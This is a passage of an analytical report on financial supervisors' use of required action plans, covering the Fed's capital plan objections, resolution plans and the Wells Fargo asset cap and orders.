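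The FCA published its findings in January 2023, six months before the first rules took effect. Many of the plans were good, with clear tasks, dates and oversight. Others listed tasks such as assessing "whether existing products deliver fair value" without any sign of how the firm would judge fair value. The FCA's *Consumer Duty implementation plans* (2023) also describes plans that barely identified who was in charge, and firms that admitted they were short of money or technology staff but did not say what they would do about it. One board approved its plan after a single question, and another without any discussion.

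These are the same gaps that the required contents of City National's action plan were meant to prevent. But the FCA used words like "some" and "many" instead of counts, so it is hard to say how common the gaps were. The FCA's feedback also had less force than an OCC objection, because no firm had to wait for the FCA to accept its plan, and the new rules would apply to a firm with a bad plan on the same day as to every other firm.

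On 31 January 2024, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, published a guideline on threats such as foreign interference (OSFI, 2024). The guideline, *Integrity and Security* (2024), gave every firm until 31 July 2024 to submit an action plan with interim deliverables. Firms then had until 31 January 2025 to meet all the new expectations except those on background checks, which were due in July 2025.

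All federally regulated institutions had to submit a plan, and OSFI staggered the dates because the guideline contained many new requirements and some related guidelines were unfinished, according to Fasken's *Final OSFI Integrity and Security Guideline Released* (2024). OSFI asked for the plans "for OSFI's review" but did not announce that it would approve or reject them. Yalkin (2024), in *Assistant Superintendent Tolga Yalkin delivers media briefing release final integrity security*, described the request more mildly, as asking firms to share plans they would be making anyway. The arrangement is closer in form to filing than to non-objection.

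A single deadline for the whole industry is easier to announce and treats competitors alike, but the regulator then receives many plans at once, which may be why the FCA read only about sixty. An order against one firm can set a deadline that suits that firm's problems, but it usually comes after something has gone wrong.

### Short and long deadlines

The FCA gave boards about three months to agree a plan, the OCC gave City National four and OSFI gave firms six. Firms given too little time may submit a list of intentions because they have not yet found out what is wrong, but too long a deadline leaves customers exposed to the problem while the firm studies it.

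The British experience partly supports the first worry. Firms struggled with the October date, according to Hogan Lovells' *Consumer Duty*, and the FCA accepted that the plans were likely to be high level because it had reviewed them so early. But other firms wrote detailed plans by the same date, so the deadline cannot explain all the weak plans. Some firms seemed to think their existing policies were good enough, and a few more months might not have changed their minds.

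How much harm a short deadline does also depends on how fast the regulator answers. Suppose a firm can write a hasty plan in 60 days or a careful one in 120, and needs another 60 days to rewrite a plan that the regulator sends back:

| Plan | Accepted on, if each answer takes 30 days | Accepted on, if each answer takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, accepted first time | Day 150 | Day 300 |
| Hasty, accepted first time | Day 90 | Day 240 |
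| Hasty, sent back once | Day 180 | Day 480 |

In this invented example, the hasty plan saves 60 days with a quick regulator if it succeeds and loses only 30 if it fails. With a slow regulator, a failed plan loses 180 days. A regulator that wants plans early should therefore also commit to answering quickly. This holds only if the regulator recognises an inadequate plan. If it doesn't, a short deadline means a bad plan is accepted sooner.

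An interim freeze makes a longer deadline safer because the firm cannot add much to its risks in the meantime. It does not reduce the risks the firm already runs, so where these are serious, the regulator needs to require some immediate protection without waiting for the full plan. A few firms in the FCA's review voluntarily made partial fixes before they had finished working out everything they needed to change.

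Regulators can also split the work into stages. OSFI sent firms a questionnaire about their existing policies, due on 2 April 2024, almost four months before their action plans were due. OSFI needed the answers for its annual report to the finance minister, but the questionnaire would also have made firms review those policies before they started planning.

Staged deadlines matter even more when one firm depends on another for information. Under the Consumer Duty, companies that design financial products had to finish their reviews by the end of April 2023 and share the information with the companies that sell those products. If the FCA had set only the July deadline, the sellers could have received that information on the day they had to comply.

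## Judging a submitted plan

Outsiders can't see how the OCC judged City National's action plan, but two other reviews of bank plans have a much fuller public record. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) judges capital plans, in which large banks explain how they would stay solvent in a crisis. The Fed and the FDIC judge resolution plans, in which banks explain how they could fail without a government bailout. Officials review many banks' plans in each round and announce which ones fell short.

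A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested plus the past profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses, and dividends and share buybacks reduce it. In 2011 the Fed began a yearly review called the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review. Each large bank's parent company (called "the bank" below) submitted a plan stating how much capital it would need, how it had calculated that amount, and how much it intended to pay shareholders. The Fed tested both the bank's numbers and the methods used to produce them, and could object to the plan on either ground.

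### The quantitative test

The Fed calculated whether each bank would still have enough capital after a severe recession. For its 2012 test, the Federal Reserve (2012) assumed that unemployment would peak at 13%, share prices would halve and house prices would fall by 21%. It estimated that the 19 banks would together lose $534 billion over nine quarters. It also assumed that they would keep paying shareholders as planned, although a bank in trouble would probably cut its payouts.

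The main result was a ratio, which in simplified form is:

(starting capital + income − losses − planned payouts) ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counting for more. In the early years of the review, the ratio of the bank's capital to these assets had to stay above 5% throughout the nine quarters, and the bank had to meet several other minimums.

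Suppose a bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and $18 billion of capital, or 9%. In the scenario it loses $7 billion more than it earns, and it plans to pay shareholders $2 billion. That leaves $9 billion, or 4.5%, and the bank fails the test. If it cuts the payout to $500 million, it keeps $10.5 billion, or 5.25%, and passes.

From 2013, the Fed showed each bank its preliminary results and let it cut its planned payouts before the Fed announced a decision. According to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2013* (2013), American Express raised its lowest ratio from 4.97% to 6.42% after such a cut.

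Banks could therefore usually avoid objections on quantitative grounds by lowering their planned payouts. Between 2013 and 2018 the Fed objected to only two plans on those grounds, Ally Financial's in 2013 and Zions Bancorporation's in 2014. Zions's ratio fell to 4.4% in the scenario, and the bank did not submit a lower payout.

### The qualitative test

A single scenario cannot show everything that might cause a particular bank to fail. In *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the Fed for relying on one severe scenario without analysing whether one was enough. Banks could also prepare for the test itself. In 2018 the Fed found that several banks with trading businesses had bought large positions to offset the losses from its hypothetical market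 shock. In a real crisis, other firms might not have been willing to provide those positions.

The Fed also judged how well each bank identified its own risks and worked out its capital needs. It could object to the plan of a bank that did this badly, even if the bank's capital ratio was strong. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) gives RBS Citizens a lowest ratio of 9.0%, the fifth highest of the 30 banks. The Fed objected to its plan but not to that of JPMorgan Chase, whose lowest ratio was 5.5%.

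The Federal Reserve's *Qualitative Assessment Framework, Process, and Summary of Results* (2018) describes six areas that reviewers judged and gives an example of a past failure in each, without naming the banks. The areas are easiest to follow in roughly the order a bank does the work.

Risk management comes first because a bank cannot plan for a risk it has not identified. One bank had a process for identifying its material risks but did not consistently use the results when it designed its crisis scenarios or estimated its losses. As a result, some of the risks it had identified did not affect its estimate of how much capital it needed.

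In scenario design, a bank invents a crisis that would hurt it in particular. One bank relied too heavily on the 2007–2009 financial crisis, although its business and risks had changed a good deal since then, so its scenario was not very stressful for its current business.

The bank then needs methods to project its losses, income and capital under the scenario. One bank's models for one of its largest portfolios missed important causes of loss and relied on unsupported assumptions and very little data. The bank's managers could not give the board reliable estimates.

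Internal controls should catch errors in a firm's plan. One bank estimated its total losses largely by hand, without proper checks, and made fundamental errors in its plan. Its board then decided on payouts using incorrect figures.

A capital policy is a bank's written rules on how much capital to hold and what to do if it runs short. One bank had not based its capital limits on a forward-looking analysis of its risks, and its policy did not set out how the bank could improve its capital position. This left managers and directors poorly prepared to act before a shortage became serious.

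Governance covers the managers who prepare the plan and the directors who approve it. Shortly before one bank submitted its plan, its managers learned that weaker lending standards had increased the risks in its most important portfolios, and that the bank had set aside too little for losses. They did not properly account for this in the plan, and the board approved a plan that gave a misleading picture of the bank's finances.

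Examiners could find several of these failures without knowing more about the business than the bank did. They could compare the bank's list of risks with its scenarios to see what was missing, or ask when managers had learned of a problem and check that date against the plan. This partly answers Coglianese and Lazer's worry that officials may not recognise good management. Projection methods are harder to judge because an examiner has to understand statistical models well enough to identify a bad one. A plan can also be entirely consistent but prepare the bank for the wrong crisis.

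### From findings to a verdict

Two kinds of team read each plan over about three months. One kind focused on a single bank, while "horizontal" teams compared one subject, such as losses on consumer loans, across many banks. A committee of senior Fed staff decided any disagreement the teams could not settle.

GAO read internal documents from the 2014 and 2015 reviews and reported that the teams rated each area from 1 (strong) to 4 (unsatisfactory). A bank rated 3 might not receive an objection that year, but it had to improve to avoid one later. A rating of 4 meant the bank had critical deficiencies and needed significant corrective action.

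The committee then grouped banks with similar ratings, which helped it notice when two teams had treated similar banks differently. But the Fed judged each bank against expectations the Fed had written, and even the lowest-ranked bank could pass. This combination seems sensible, because a ranking alone would always have put one bank last, however good it was, and without comparisons between banks each team might have read the written expectations differently.

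The expectations also depended on the bank's size and complexity. The largest and most complex banks needed a formal process for identifying risks, with quarterly updates, and had to use quantitative methods to manage those risks. Simpler banks could have a less formal process.

When deciding whether to recommend an objection, staff considered how severe, widespread, long-lasting and important the weaknesses were. One fundamental weakness could be enough if it made the whole plan unreliable. Citigroup's 2014 plan had several lesser ones. The bank could not adequately project income and losses for important parts of its global business, and its scenarios did not reflect the full range of its activities. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before. The Federal Reserve said no single weakness would have justified an objection, but together they cast doubt on the whole process.

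The Fed could also give a conditional non-objection, which let the bank go ahead with its plan but required it to correct named weaknesses by a set date. Staff might recommend this if the weaknesses were significant but the bank could correct them fairly quickly. In 2013 the Fed let JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs start their planned payouts but required them to submit new plans by the end of September. If they had not corrected the weaknesses by then, the Fed could still object.

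The Board of Governors, which heads the Fed, made the final decision. By late 2016 it had voted only on the banks for which staff recommended an objection or a conditional non-objection.

### Outcomes from 2012 to 2020

| Year | Banks reviewed | Objections | Conditional non-objections | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 19 | Not in the Fed's announcement | Not in the Fed's announcement | Four banks did not stay above every capital minimum |
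| 2013 | 18 | 2 (Ally, BB&T) | 2 (Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase) | Ally on both grounds, the others qualitative |
| 2014 | 30 | 5 (Citigroup, HSBC, RBS Citizens, Santander, Zions) | 0 | Zions quantitative, the others qualitative |
| 2015 | 31 | 2 (Deutsche Bank, Santander) | 1 (Bank of America) | Qualitative |
| 2016 | 33 | 2 (Deutsche Bank, Santander) | 1 (Morgan Stanley) | Qualitative |
| 2017 | 34 | 0 | 1 (Capital One) | Qualitative |
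| 2018 | 35 | 1 (Deutsche Bank) | 3 (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, State Street) | Deutsche Bank qualitative; Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on capital ratios; State Street on losses if a major trading partner defaulted |
| 2019 | 18 | 0 | 1 (Credit Suisse) | Qualitative |
| 2020 | More than 30 | None announced | None announced | The Fed limited payouts at all large banks instead |

The foreign bank names refer to those banks' American subsidiaries. From 2013 to 2018 the Fed objected 12 times in 181 reviews, and 11 of those objections were based at least partly on qualitative grounds. Banks therefore had most reason to fear the qualitative test.

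McCarthy and Khan report in *CCAR results surprise analysts* that in 2014 the Fed objected to the plans of four of the 12 banks going through the review for the first time, but only one of the other 18. Banks may have learned from the review, or the earlier participants may just have had several years to meet the Fed's expectations.

The lack of objections in 2017 looks better than it was because the Fed had just exempted large but less complex banks from the qualitative test, leaving 13 of the 34 subject to it. Santander was among those exempted, a year after its third objection in a row. In *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2016* (2016), the Federal Reserve reported broad weaknesses and insufficient progress at both Santander and Deutsche Bank. Deutsche Bank's new American holding company had a confidential review in 2017. When it entered the public review in 2018, the Fed objected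 to its plan, mainly because of weak data, controls and forecasting (Federal Reserve, 2018).

The Fed's conditional non-objections to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in 2018 were unusual because both banks would have fallen below the required capital levels under the plans they first submitted. The Fed attributed this partly to a one-time reduction in their capital from a change in tax law, and let them keep their payouts at recent levels. It was reasonable to treat a one-time reduction differently from a recurring one, but the decision shows that officials used discretion in the quantitative test as well.

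### What an objection stopped

After an objection, a bank could not pay dividends or buy back shares unless the Fed stated in writing that it did not object to the payment. The bank had to correct the problems before it submitted another plan, but it could continue its other business.

In practice the Fed was more lenient than its rule. In 2014 it let all five banks continue their existing payouts and blocked only the increases they had requested. Borak reported in *Fed Extends Deadline for Resubmitted Capital Plans* that four of them had until 26 June to submit new plans, but they asked for more time and the Fed gave them until 5 January. The four banks may have preferred another six months without a higher dividend to the risk of a second public rejection.

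### The complaint about unstated standards

Investors often could not tell why a bank had failed. McCarthy and Khan quote two analysts who had noticed that one or two banks that seemed certain to pass failed every year: "From the outside, it is difficult to understand why these flukes occur." Another analyst called the 2014 objection to Citigroup a "huge" surprise, even though the bank had recently discovered a $400 million loss at a Mexican subsidiary.

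GAO largely agreed with this complaint. The Fed named the areas in which a bank had failed but did not explain the failures. In 2016, for example, it called one bank's risk measurement, stress testing and data systems deficient without saying how. It also had not published its rating scale or described its review teams, which its staff regarded as internal matters. GAO pointed out that the Fed already published a good deal about its methods for the quantitative test and for ordinary bank examinations.

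The banks knew more than the public because each received a confidential letter on its weaknesses. In December 2015 the Fed had also gathered its expectations into two published letters. But it had not updated its account of the industry's stronger and weaker practices since 2014, although it expected banks to keep improving. The Fed governor Daniel Tarullo spoke of continuing "to raise expectations" when he announced the 2014 results. A bank that had done enough one year could not be sure that the same work would be enough the next.

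The Fed generally accepted GAO's recommendations, and from 2017 it published a fuller account of the qualitative review, including past deficiencies. In 2019 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, still thought the Fed explained too little about its stress tests.

### The 2019 rule

In March 2019 the Fed began phasing out qualitative objections. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2019), a bank no longer faced one if it had been subject to a possible objection for four years in a row and had passed in the fourth. For most other banks, the Fed gave up the power at the start of 2021, but a bank that failed in its fourth year would remain subject to objection until it passed. The rule immediately reduced the number of banks that could face an objection from about 18 to about six.

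The Fed's main reason was that the objections had achieved their purpose, which was to give banks a strong incentive to correct the poor risk management the Fed had seen during the financial crisis. Most banks now met its expectations or came close, and the largest had added more than $700 billion of common equity, the most loss-absorbing form of capital, since 2009. The Fed also had a new rating system for judging capital planning year-round.

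Several commenters supported the proposed change, arguing that judgements about a bank's internal processes belonged in ordinary supervision and that an unexpected public objection could harm the bank in the markets. They also complained that fear of an objection made banks produce a great deal of documentation and build extra models. The Fed estimated that the rule would save each bank about 3,000 of the nearly 12,000 hours it spent on record-keeping each year. Twelve thousand hours is roughly the work of six full-time employees, which does not seem much for a bank with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, but the estimate may have missed part of the burden.

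The Fed's evidence of improvement was weaker than it sounded. It came largely from the 2018 review, which covered fewer subjects than earlier ones. In that review, the Fed found that many banks' internal controls still fell below its expectations.

Two commenters wanted to keep the objections. One argued that they helped ensure the integrity of the data banks used in their stress tests. There was some basis for this, since four banks had submitted incorrect data in 2015 and the Federal Reserve (2015) had to publish corrected results. In 2013, ten days before the Fed objected to its plan, BB&T announced that it had to revise its risk-weighted assets. The Fed did not publicly connect the revision to the objection, but a bank that miscalculates its risk-weighted assets also miscalculates its capital ratio.

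Supporters of keeping qualitative objections argued more broadly that the threat of public failure had driven the improvement, so removing it might let standards slip. The Fed credited the objections with giving banks "helpful focus". Of the six banks that received one in 2013 or 2014, five passed the following year, while the sixth, Santander, failed twice more.

This record fits the argument but doesn't prove it. The Fed was assessing the results of its own programme, and the banks were also receiving private findings of problems they had to correct. The growth in capital doesn't prove the argument either, since new international capital rules, better profits and the quantitative test all contributed. Still, before 2014 Citigroup had left some problems uncorrected despite a private finding, and it passed in 2015 after a public objection. Publicity probably helped at banks whose managers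 could fix the problems but had not made them a priority. It helped less at Santander and Deutsche Bank, where the problems affected the whole planning process.

### What replaced the objections

The Fed now judges capital planning through a rating system for large financial institutions. Each bank receives separate ratings for capital, liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time), and governance and controls. Examiners still compare banks and can require a bank to correct a weakness. A poor rating can lead to enforcement action, and the Fed can still publicly order a bank to reduce its payouts. But the ratings are confidential, and the Fed no longer announces each year whether it objects to a bank's capital plan.

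In March 2020 the Fed also replaced the quantitative objection with a stress capital buffer, whose size depends partly on how far a bank's capital ratio falls in the stress test. A bank whose capital drops into the buffer faces automatic limits on its payouts, so officials no longer have to object to its plan. That June, during the pandemic, the Fed went beyond these automatic limits and temporarily suspended buybacks and capped dividends at all large banks.

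The rating system was still in place going into 2026, but the Fed had relaxed the consequences of a deficient rating. Under a change announced in November 2025, a bank can have one rating in the milder of the two deficient grades and keep its "well managed" status, which it needs for certain acquisitions and new activities. Previously, a single deficient rating was enough to lose that status. Between 2017 and 2025, the Fed gave up most of the public pressure on capital planning and then some of the private pressure.

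### Resolution plans

The Dodd-Frank Act also requires the largest banks to plan for their own failure. A resolution plan, often called a living will, describes how a bank could go through ordinary bankruptcy without bringing down other firms or needing public money. Nobody can fully test such a plan until the bank fails, so the Fed and the FDIC must judge beforehand whether it is credible.

The two agencies grade the weaknesses they find. A "deficiency" could undermine the plan's feasibility, and the bank must correct it and resubmit. If it does not, the agencies can raise its capital requirements or restrict its growth, activities or operations, and after two years they can order it to sell parts of its business. A "shortcoming" is less serious but still raises questions about whether the plan would work. The bank usually has until its next plan to fix it, though the agencies may later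 treat an uncorrected shortcoming as a deficiency.

A weakness in a plan counts as a deficiency only if the Fed and the FDIC both agree that it is one. On 13 April 2016 they announced that they had jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The five banks had until 1 October to correct the deficiencies. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Fed alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank faced the October deadline.

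Four of the five corrected their deficiencies. In December 2016 the agencies found that Wells Fargo had not corrected two of its three. It had not done enough to simplify its legal structure so the group could be broken up, or to ensure that shared services, such as technology, would keep running during a bankruptcy. The agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. They gave it until 31 March 2017 to submit a better plan, and said they would otherwise cap its non-bank and securities-dealing assets at their September 2016 level.

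These restrictions suited the problem, because every new subsidiary would have made Wells Fargo harder to take apart. They probably cost the bank little at first, since most of its business was American, but the threatened cap would have cost it more. Wells Fargo submitted a revised plan, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017.

In June 2024 the Fed and the FDIC announced weaknesses in the 2023 plans of four of the eight largest banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Each weakness concerned how the bank would unwind its derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Fed considered it a shortcoming. Because the agencies disagreed, Citigroup had only a shortcoming to correct. All four banks had to address the problem in their latest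 plans, due on 1 July 2025.

A second agency can catch what the first one misses, but when both must agree before a penalty is possible, the more lenient agency determines whether there can be one. Congress may have wanted to protect banks this way, since the agencies can eventually break up a bank. The Citigroup case also shows how hard it is to distinguish "could undermine" from "raises questions about", since two groups of experts read the same plan and classified the same weakness differently.

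### What made the standards usable

Published criteria worked best where a bank could use them to check its own plan. A bank could compare its capital ratio with a published minimum and cut its payout if necessary. No such number exists for governance or scenario design, and telling a bank that its process must be "robust" helps little. An example of a bank that left known risks out of its scenarios is more useful, because other banks can look for the same mistake. The Fed published most of its 12 objections before it gave the public examples this specific.

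Comparing firms also helped examiners apply words like "robust". When most banks can calculate how much they would lose if a trading partner failed, and one cannot, the examiner can judge that bank's system without defining a perfect one. Tarullo called the review "regular, structured, and comparative" in a statement released by the Federal Reserve (2013). But comparison needs enough similar firms, and it cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make.

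Graded outcomes let officials act on a serious weakness without stopping the whole plan. All five banks that received a conditional non-objection between 2013 and 2017 received a plain non-objection the next year. The Fed had chosen this outcome for banks it expected to improve quickly, so the condition may not fully explain their improvement. But if its only choices had been to object or not, the Fed would have had to overlook the banks' weaknesses or block payouts it thought they could afford.

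The penalty was known in advance and mild enough to use. If every objection had stopped all dividends, the Fed might have hesitated to object to a bank as important as Citigroup, for fear of alarming the markets. By blocking only the increase, it could object without endangering the bank. It kept the power to stop all payouts, just as the agencies kept a cap on assets in reserve for Wells Fargo.

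## Sending plans back, following up and closing the case

Wells Fargo avoided the cap that regulators had threatened over its resolution plan, but in February 2018 the Fed limited the whole company's growth for another reason. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened an estimated 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The Fed blamed the board of directors for failing to oversee how the company managed such risks.

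The Fed ordered Wells Fargo's directors to submit two plans within sixty days, one for overseeing the company better and one for managing its compliance and operational risk. Operational risk is the risk of losses from failures by a company's people, systems or procedures. Wells Fargo's total assets could not rise above their level at the end of 2017 until the Fed had accepted the plans and the company had carried them out and completed an outside review.

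Letters between a bank and its supervisors normally stay secret. Many of Wells Fargo's became public in March 2020, when congressional staff who had obtained them published two rival accounts. The House Financial Services Committee's Democratic staff wrote *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), and its Republican staff wrote *Uniquely Flawed* (2020). The accounts differ on which officials to blame but describe the plans in much the same way.

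### Two rejections in thirteen months

| Date | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2018 | The Fed issued its order | |
| 3 April 2018 | Wells Fargo submitted its first plans | 60 days |
| 7 May 2018 | The Fed rejected them | 34 days |
| 31 October 2018 | Wells Fargo submitted new plans, after two extensions | 177 days |
| 11 March 2019 | The Fed rejected the new plans | 131 days |
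| 3 June 2025 | The Fed lifted the cap on assets | Over 6 years |
| 5 March 2026 | The Fed ended the order | 9 months |

Fed staff called Wells Fargo's first plans "materially incomplete" and said they could not judge whether the plans were adequate. The bank had left out milestones and timelines, so the Fed could not have measured its progress. It also had not explained how it would manage operational risks it had identified itself.

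The company should have known what the Fed wanted. Fed staff met its managers every week and told them the plans had to identify the root causes of the problems, describe how each programme would work once fixed, set out the steps for getting there, and make clear who was responsible. After the rejection, the Fed gave the company ninety days to try again, then extended the deadline twice and let it submit the plans in two parts. Fed staff also met the managers less often to give them time to use the advice they already had.

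The second version was better. The Fed found the part about the board "generally acceptable", but the plan for operational risk still had large gaps. Wells Fargo had also made many small mistakes, such as marking its progress incorrectly and proposing timeframes that made no sense to the Fed. Together, these mistakes made the plan hard to believe.

The Fed told Wells Fargo to take the time it needed on the next version and warned that a third failure could lead to further action. The company said it would resubmit by 30 April 2020, more than a year after the second rejection. A long deadline was reasonable for a firm that had twice submitted incomplete plans, but the cap, like City National's freeze, did not address the risks its customers already faced.

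Wells Fargo spent 237 of the 402 days between the order and the second rejection preparing plans, and the Fed spent the other 165 reviewing them. Faster reviews would have saved a few months, but most of the delay came from the company.

### "A plan for a plan"

The OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also kept rejecting Wells Fargo's plans. Both had issued orders over the unauthorised accounts in September 2016. In February 2017 the OCC declined to approve the bank's plan to compensate customers, because the bank was still developing key parts and had described them only in general terms. That December the CFPB found a separate compliance plan too vague to show whether the bank would correct its problems.

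The two agencies issued further orders on 20 April 2018. They had found that Wells Fargo charged car buyers for insurance they did not need, and charged mortgage applicants for delays that the bank had sometimes caused. The bank sent the OCC its first plans under the new order on 19 June. The OCC replied 35 days later that the plans lacked substance and detail. It also objected that the plan for the car insurance customers would treat some of them differently from others who had suffered similar harm.

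CFPB officials complained that they often received "a plan for a plan". The bank would submit a framework as if it were finished and, when officials questioned it, promise to fill in the details later. Its first plan for compensating the car insurance customers left out those from one of its two types of car lending. An OCC official told the Republican staff that if a plan was supposed to have fifteen milestones, the bank would meet the deadline by submitting it with some of them missing.

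By the end of January 2020, the CFPB had still not approved either plan required under its 2016 order, though Wells Fargo had submitted the compliance plan three times and the compensation plan four times. The Democratic staff put the delay at more than four years, but by the dates in their own account it was less than three years and five months.

The CFPB granted every extension the bank requested, and in return negotiated what the next version of the plans would contain. This seems sensible, but the plans were still incomplete when the extra time ran out. The OCC had a more basic problem. The bank sometimes emailed at the last minute to say it would miss a deadline, and sometimes the OCC had to find out for itself.

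A single rejection does not necessarily indicate a serious problem. A CFPB official said that other large banks did not always get their plans right the first time either, but that their mistakes were usually narrow and they corrected them quickly.

Regulators and the bank also disagreed about how much help a firm should get. In November 2017 Betsy Duke, the board's vice chair and a former Fed governor, asked the CFPB to identify what needed updating so that the bank could complete a final plan. Officials thought it was not their job to design the plan, and the Republican staff agreed. Duke's frustration resembles banks' complaint that they had to guess what would satisfy examiners in the Fed's capital reviews. It is less convincing here because the Republican staff found that regulators constantly told the bank what they expected and still received incomplete plans. If officials supply the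 missing parts, they get a better document but learn less about whether the managers understand their own problem.

A shortage of expertise explains the failures better. Wells Fargo relied on consultants to write plans that the OCC expected the bank to write itself. A company witness told the committee that outside consultants don't know the company, and that the bank had recently begun involving people from the business in building the plans.

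Naming a responsible manager did not solve this either. Wells Fargo put a finance executive with no apparent background in consumer compliance in charge of its new complaints office. The office struggled to build a company-wide system for handling complaints, and in April 2019 the bank moved the completion date to 30 September 2021. The OCC had first told the bank in 2009 to build a system for monitoring complaints.

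### Checking that the firm does what it planned

Even a plan that regulators accept may change little. In November 2013 the Fed and Wells Fargo signed a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement that gave the company's board sixty days to submit a plan for managing risk across the company. The Fed rejected the first version in March 2014 and approved a later one that December. A year later, Fed staff wrote that the company had built frameworks and documented its practices but was still having serious breakdowns. The staff attributed these to problems of culture and structure that "further documentation cannot solve".

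A supervisor therefore needs evidence from outside the plan. At City National, the OCC required several layers of checking, starting with the bank's managers. The compliance committee had to report progress every quarter, and the chief risk officer had to tell the board where the bank was not following its risk governance framework. The officer's first assessment was due within 120 days of the OCC's non-objection to the framework, with updates at least once a year.

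Managers know most about the work, but they are also judging their own performance. In February 2019 the OCC complained that Wells Fargo was missing completion dates and not promptly reporting that it had missed them.

City National's internal auditors made the next check. They had to test whether the risk governance framework was well designed and whether managers followed it. They also had to test enough actual transactions as part of their audits. If managers made a correction late or badly, the auditors had to tell the board's audit committee. But the OCC had also found weaknesses in the audit department, including in its methods for validation, which means checking that a correction has been carried out, works, and has kept working. The bank therefore had to correct problems in the audit department while relying on it to check other corrections.

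Examiners can then read the auditors' papers, interview staff and test records themselves. The more records they test, the more likely they are to find any remaining failures. Suppose a bank claims it now reviews all its high-risk customers on time, but has missed 5% of the reviews. An examiner who checks 20 files at random has about a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 60 files, the chance falls to about 5%.

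Regulators can also require an outside reviewer, but the reviewer needs access to the firm's documents. Under the 2016 orders, Wells Fargo had to hire an independent consultant to examine its sales practices, and it chose the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The bank then withheld some board minutes and emails sent by its chief executive, citing legal privilege. The CFPB objected, but the bank refused to hand them over. The CFPB later concluded that this had affected the consultant's tests and understanding of what had gone wrong.

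### The test for compliance

In the City National order, the OCC also defined what the bank must show before it counts as compliant. The table applies each part of the test to an invented example, a promise to review every high-risk customer once a year:

| Part of the test | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Adopted | The bank has approved a rule requiring the reviews |
| Implemented | It has trained staff and set up a system to schedule them |
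| Adhered to | Customer files show that staff complete the reviews on time |
| Effective | Reviewers notice suspicious customers and act on what they find |
| Verified and validated by the OCC | Examiners have checked the evidence and are satisfied that the correction works |
| Sustained | The results hold up over time, including when staff are busy or have changed |

The OCC did not say how long a correction must last, but the period presumably depends on the task. A bank can show within months that a daily check works, but it needs more than a year to show that it can keep up an annual review.

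The requirement that a correction be effective also protects the OCC against its own mistakes. If officials fail to notice that a plan is too weak, the bank may carry it out faithfully without solving the problem, and it would still not be in compliance. The OCC never promised that the plan would work, though managers might think the outcome unfair because the OCC had reviewed their plan.

### How Wells Fargo's order ended

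The Fed closed the Wells Fargo case in two stages. In June 2025 it lifted the asset cap, saying that it had reviewed the company's repairs and the required outside assessments and had made its own assessment of governance and risk management (Federal Reserve, 2025). It kept the rest of the order in force. In March 2026 it announced the end of the order (Federal Reserve, 2026). By then Wells Fargo had completed two third-party reviews and satisfied the Fed that it had met every condition, including showing that its improvements had made its risk management effective.

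The cap lasted seven years and four months, and the whole order eight years and one month. Ending the restrictions in stages let the Fed lift the cap in response to substantial progress while still requiring the company to finish the remaining work. If the Fed could only have ended all the restrictions at once, it would have had to keep the cap for another nine months or end the order too early.

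The Fed announced its conclusions but not the evidence behind them, so outsiders can't tell how demanding its final review was or how much the cap helped. The cap did not produce a good plan quickly, since Wells Fargo still had no acceptable plan two years later.

The cap may also have encouraged managers to focus on getting it lifted. The Democratic staff concluded that key leaders cared more about this than about correcting the weaknesses that had led to the cap. The same attitude had appeared before the cap existed, in an April 2017 email. In it, the chief risk officer suggested promising any unspent compensation money to charity, but only after the OCC and the CFPB had released the bank from their 2016 orders. A firm with this attitude will do whatever ends the order, so regulators need to set conditions that are hard to meet without fixing the problem.

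New leadership probably helped. Charles Scharf became chief executive in October 2019, and an OCC official told the Republican staff that the bank met most of its many deadlines at the end of that year. The official still thought progress was slow.

### From private finding to public order

American supervisors usually begin with a private finding, which lets a bank correct a weakness without alarming its customers or investors. If the bank does not correct it, they can escalate. Regulators used most of the available steps against Wells Fargo:

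| Step | Effect | Example at Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory finding | The bank must correct a weakness, in private | In 2009 the OCC told the bank to build a system for monitoring complaints |
| Private agreement or order | The bank must submit and follow a plan | In 2013 the Fed signed its memorandum of understanding |
| Public order, often with a fine | The bank must make corrections that the public knows about | In 2016 the OCC and the CFPB issued their orders on sales practices |
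| Limit on growth or activities | The bank loses business until it makes the corrections | In 2018 the Fed capped the company's assets |
| Action against individuals | Executives pay fines or leave the industry | In 2020 the OCC banned the former chief executive John Stumpf from banking and fined him $17.5 million |
| Loss of charter or deposit insurance | The bank can no longer operate as a bank | Not used |

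City National knew from the start that the OCC had reserved the right to impose penalties, demand more capital, make the bank simplify its operations, or restrict its growth, activities or dividends if it failed to correct its problems.

At Wells Fargo, regulators spent years on the first two steps. In 2010 the OCC and senior managers discussed some 700 complaints from employees that colleagues were gaming the bank's sales incentives, but the OCC did not require an investigation. It planned to examine the incentives in 2013 but carried out only a high-level review, which included a slide presentation from the bank. In April 2015 it judged the branch business's oversight of complaints satisfactory. Two months later it issued five findings on sales practices, one of them about complaints. In 2017 the OCC's own reviewers concluded that the agency had not acted in a timely and effective way.

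The Fed found basic weaknesses in Wells Fargo's compliance during a December 2012 inspection, but it didn't issue a public order until just over five years later. In October 2016 it downgraded several parts of its assessment of the company but left the overall rating unchanged because the company managed its financial risks well.

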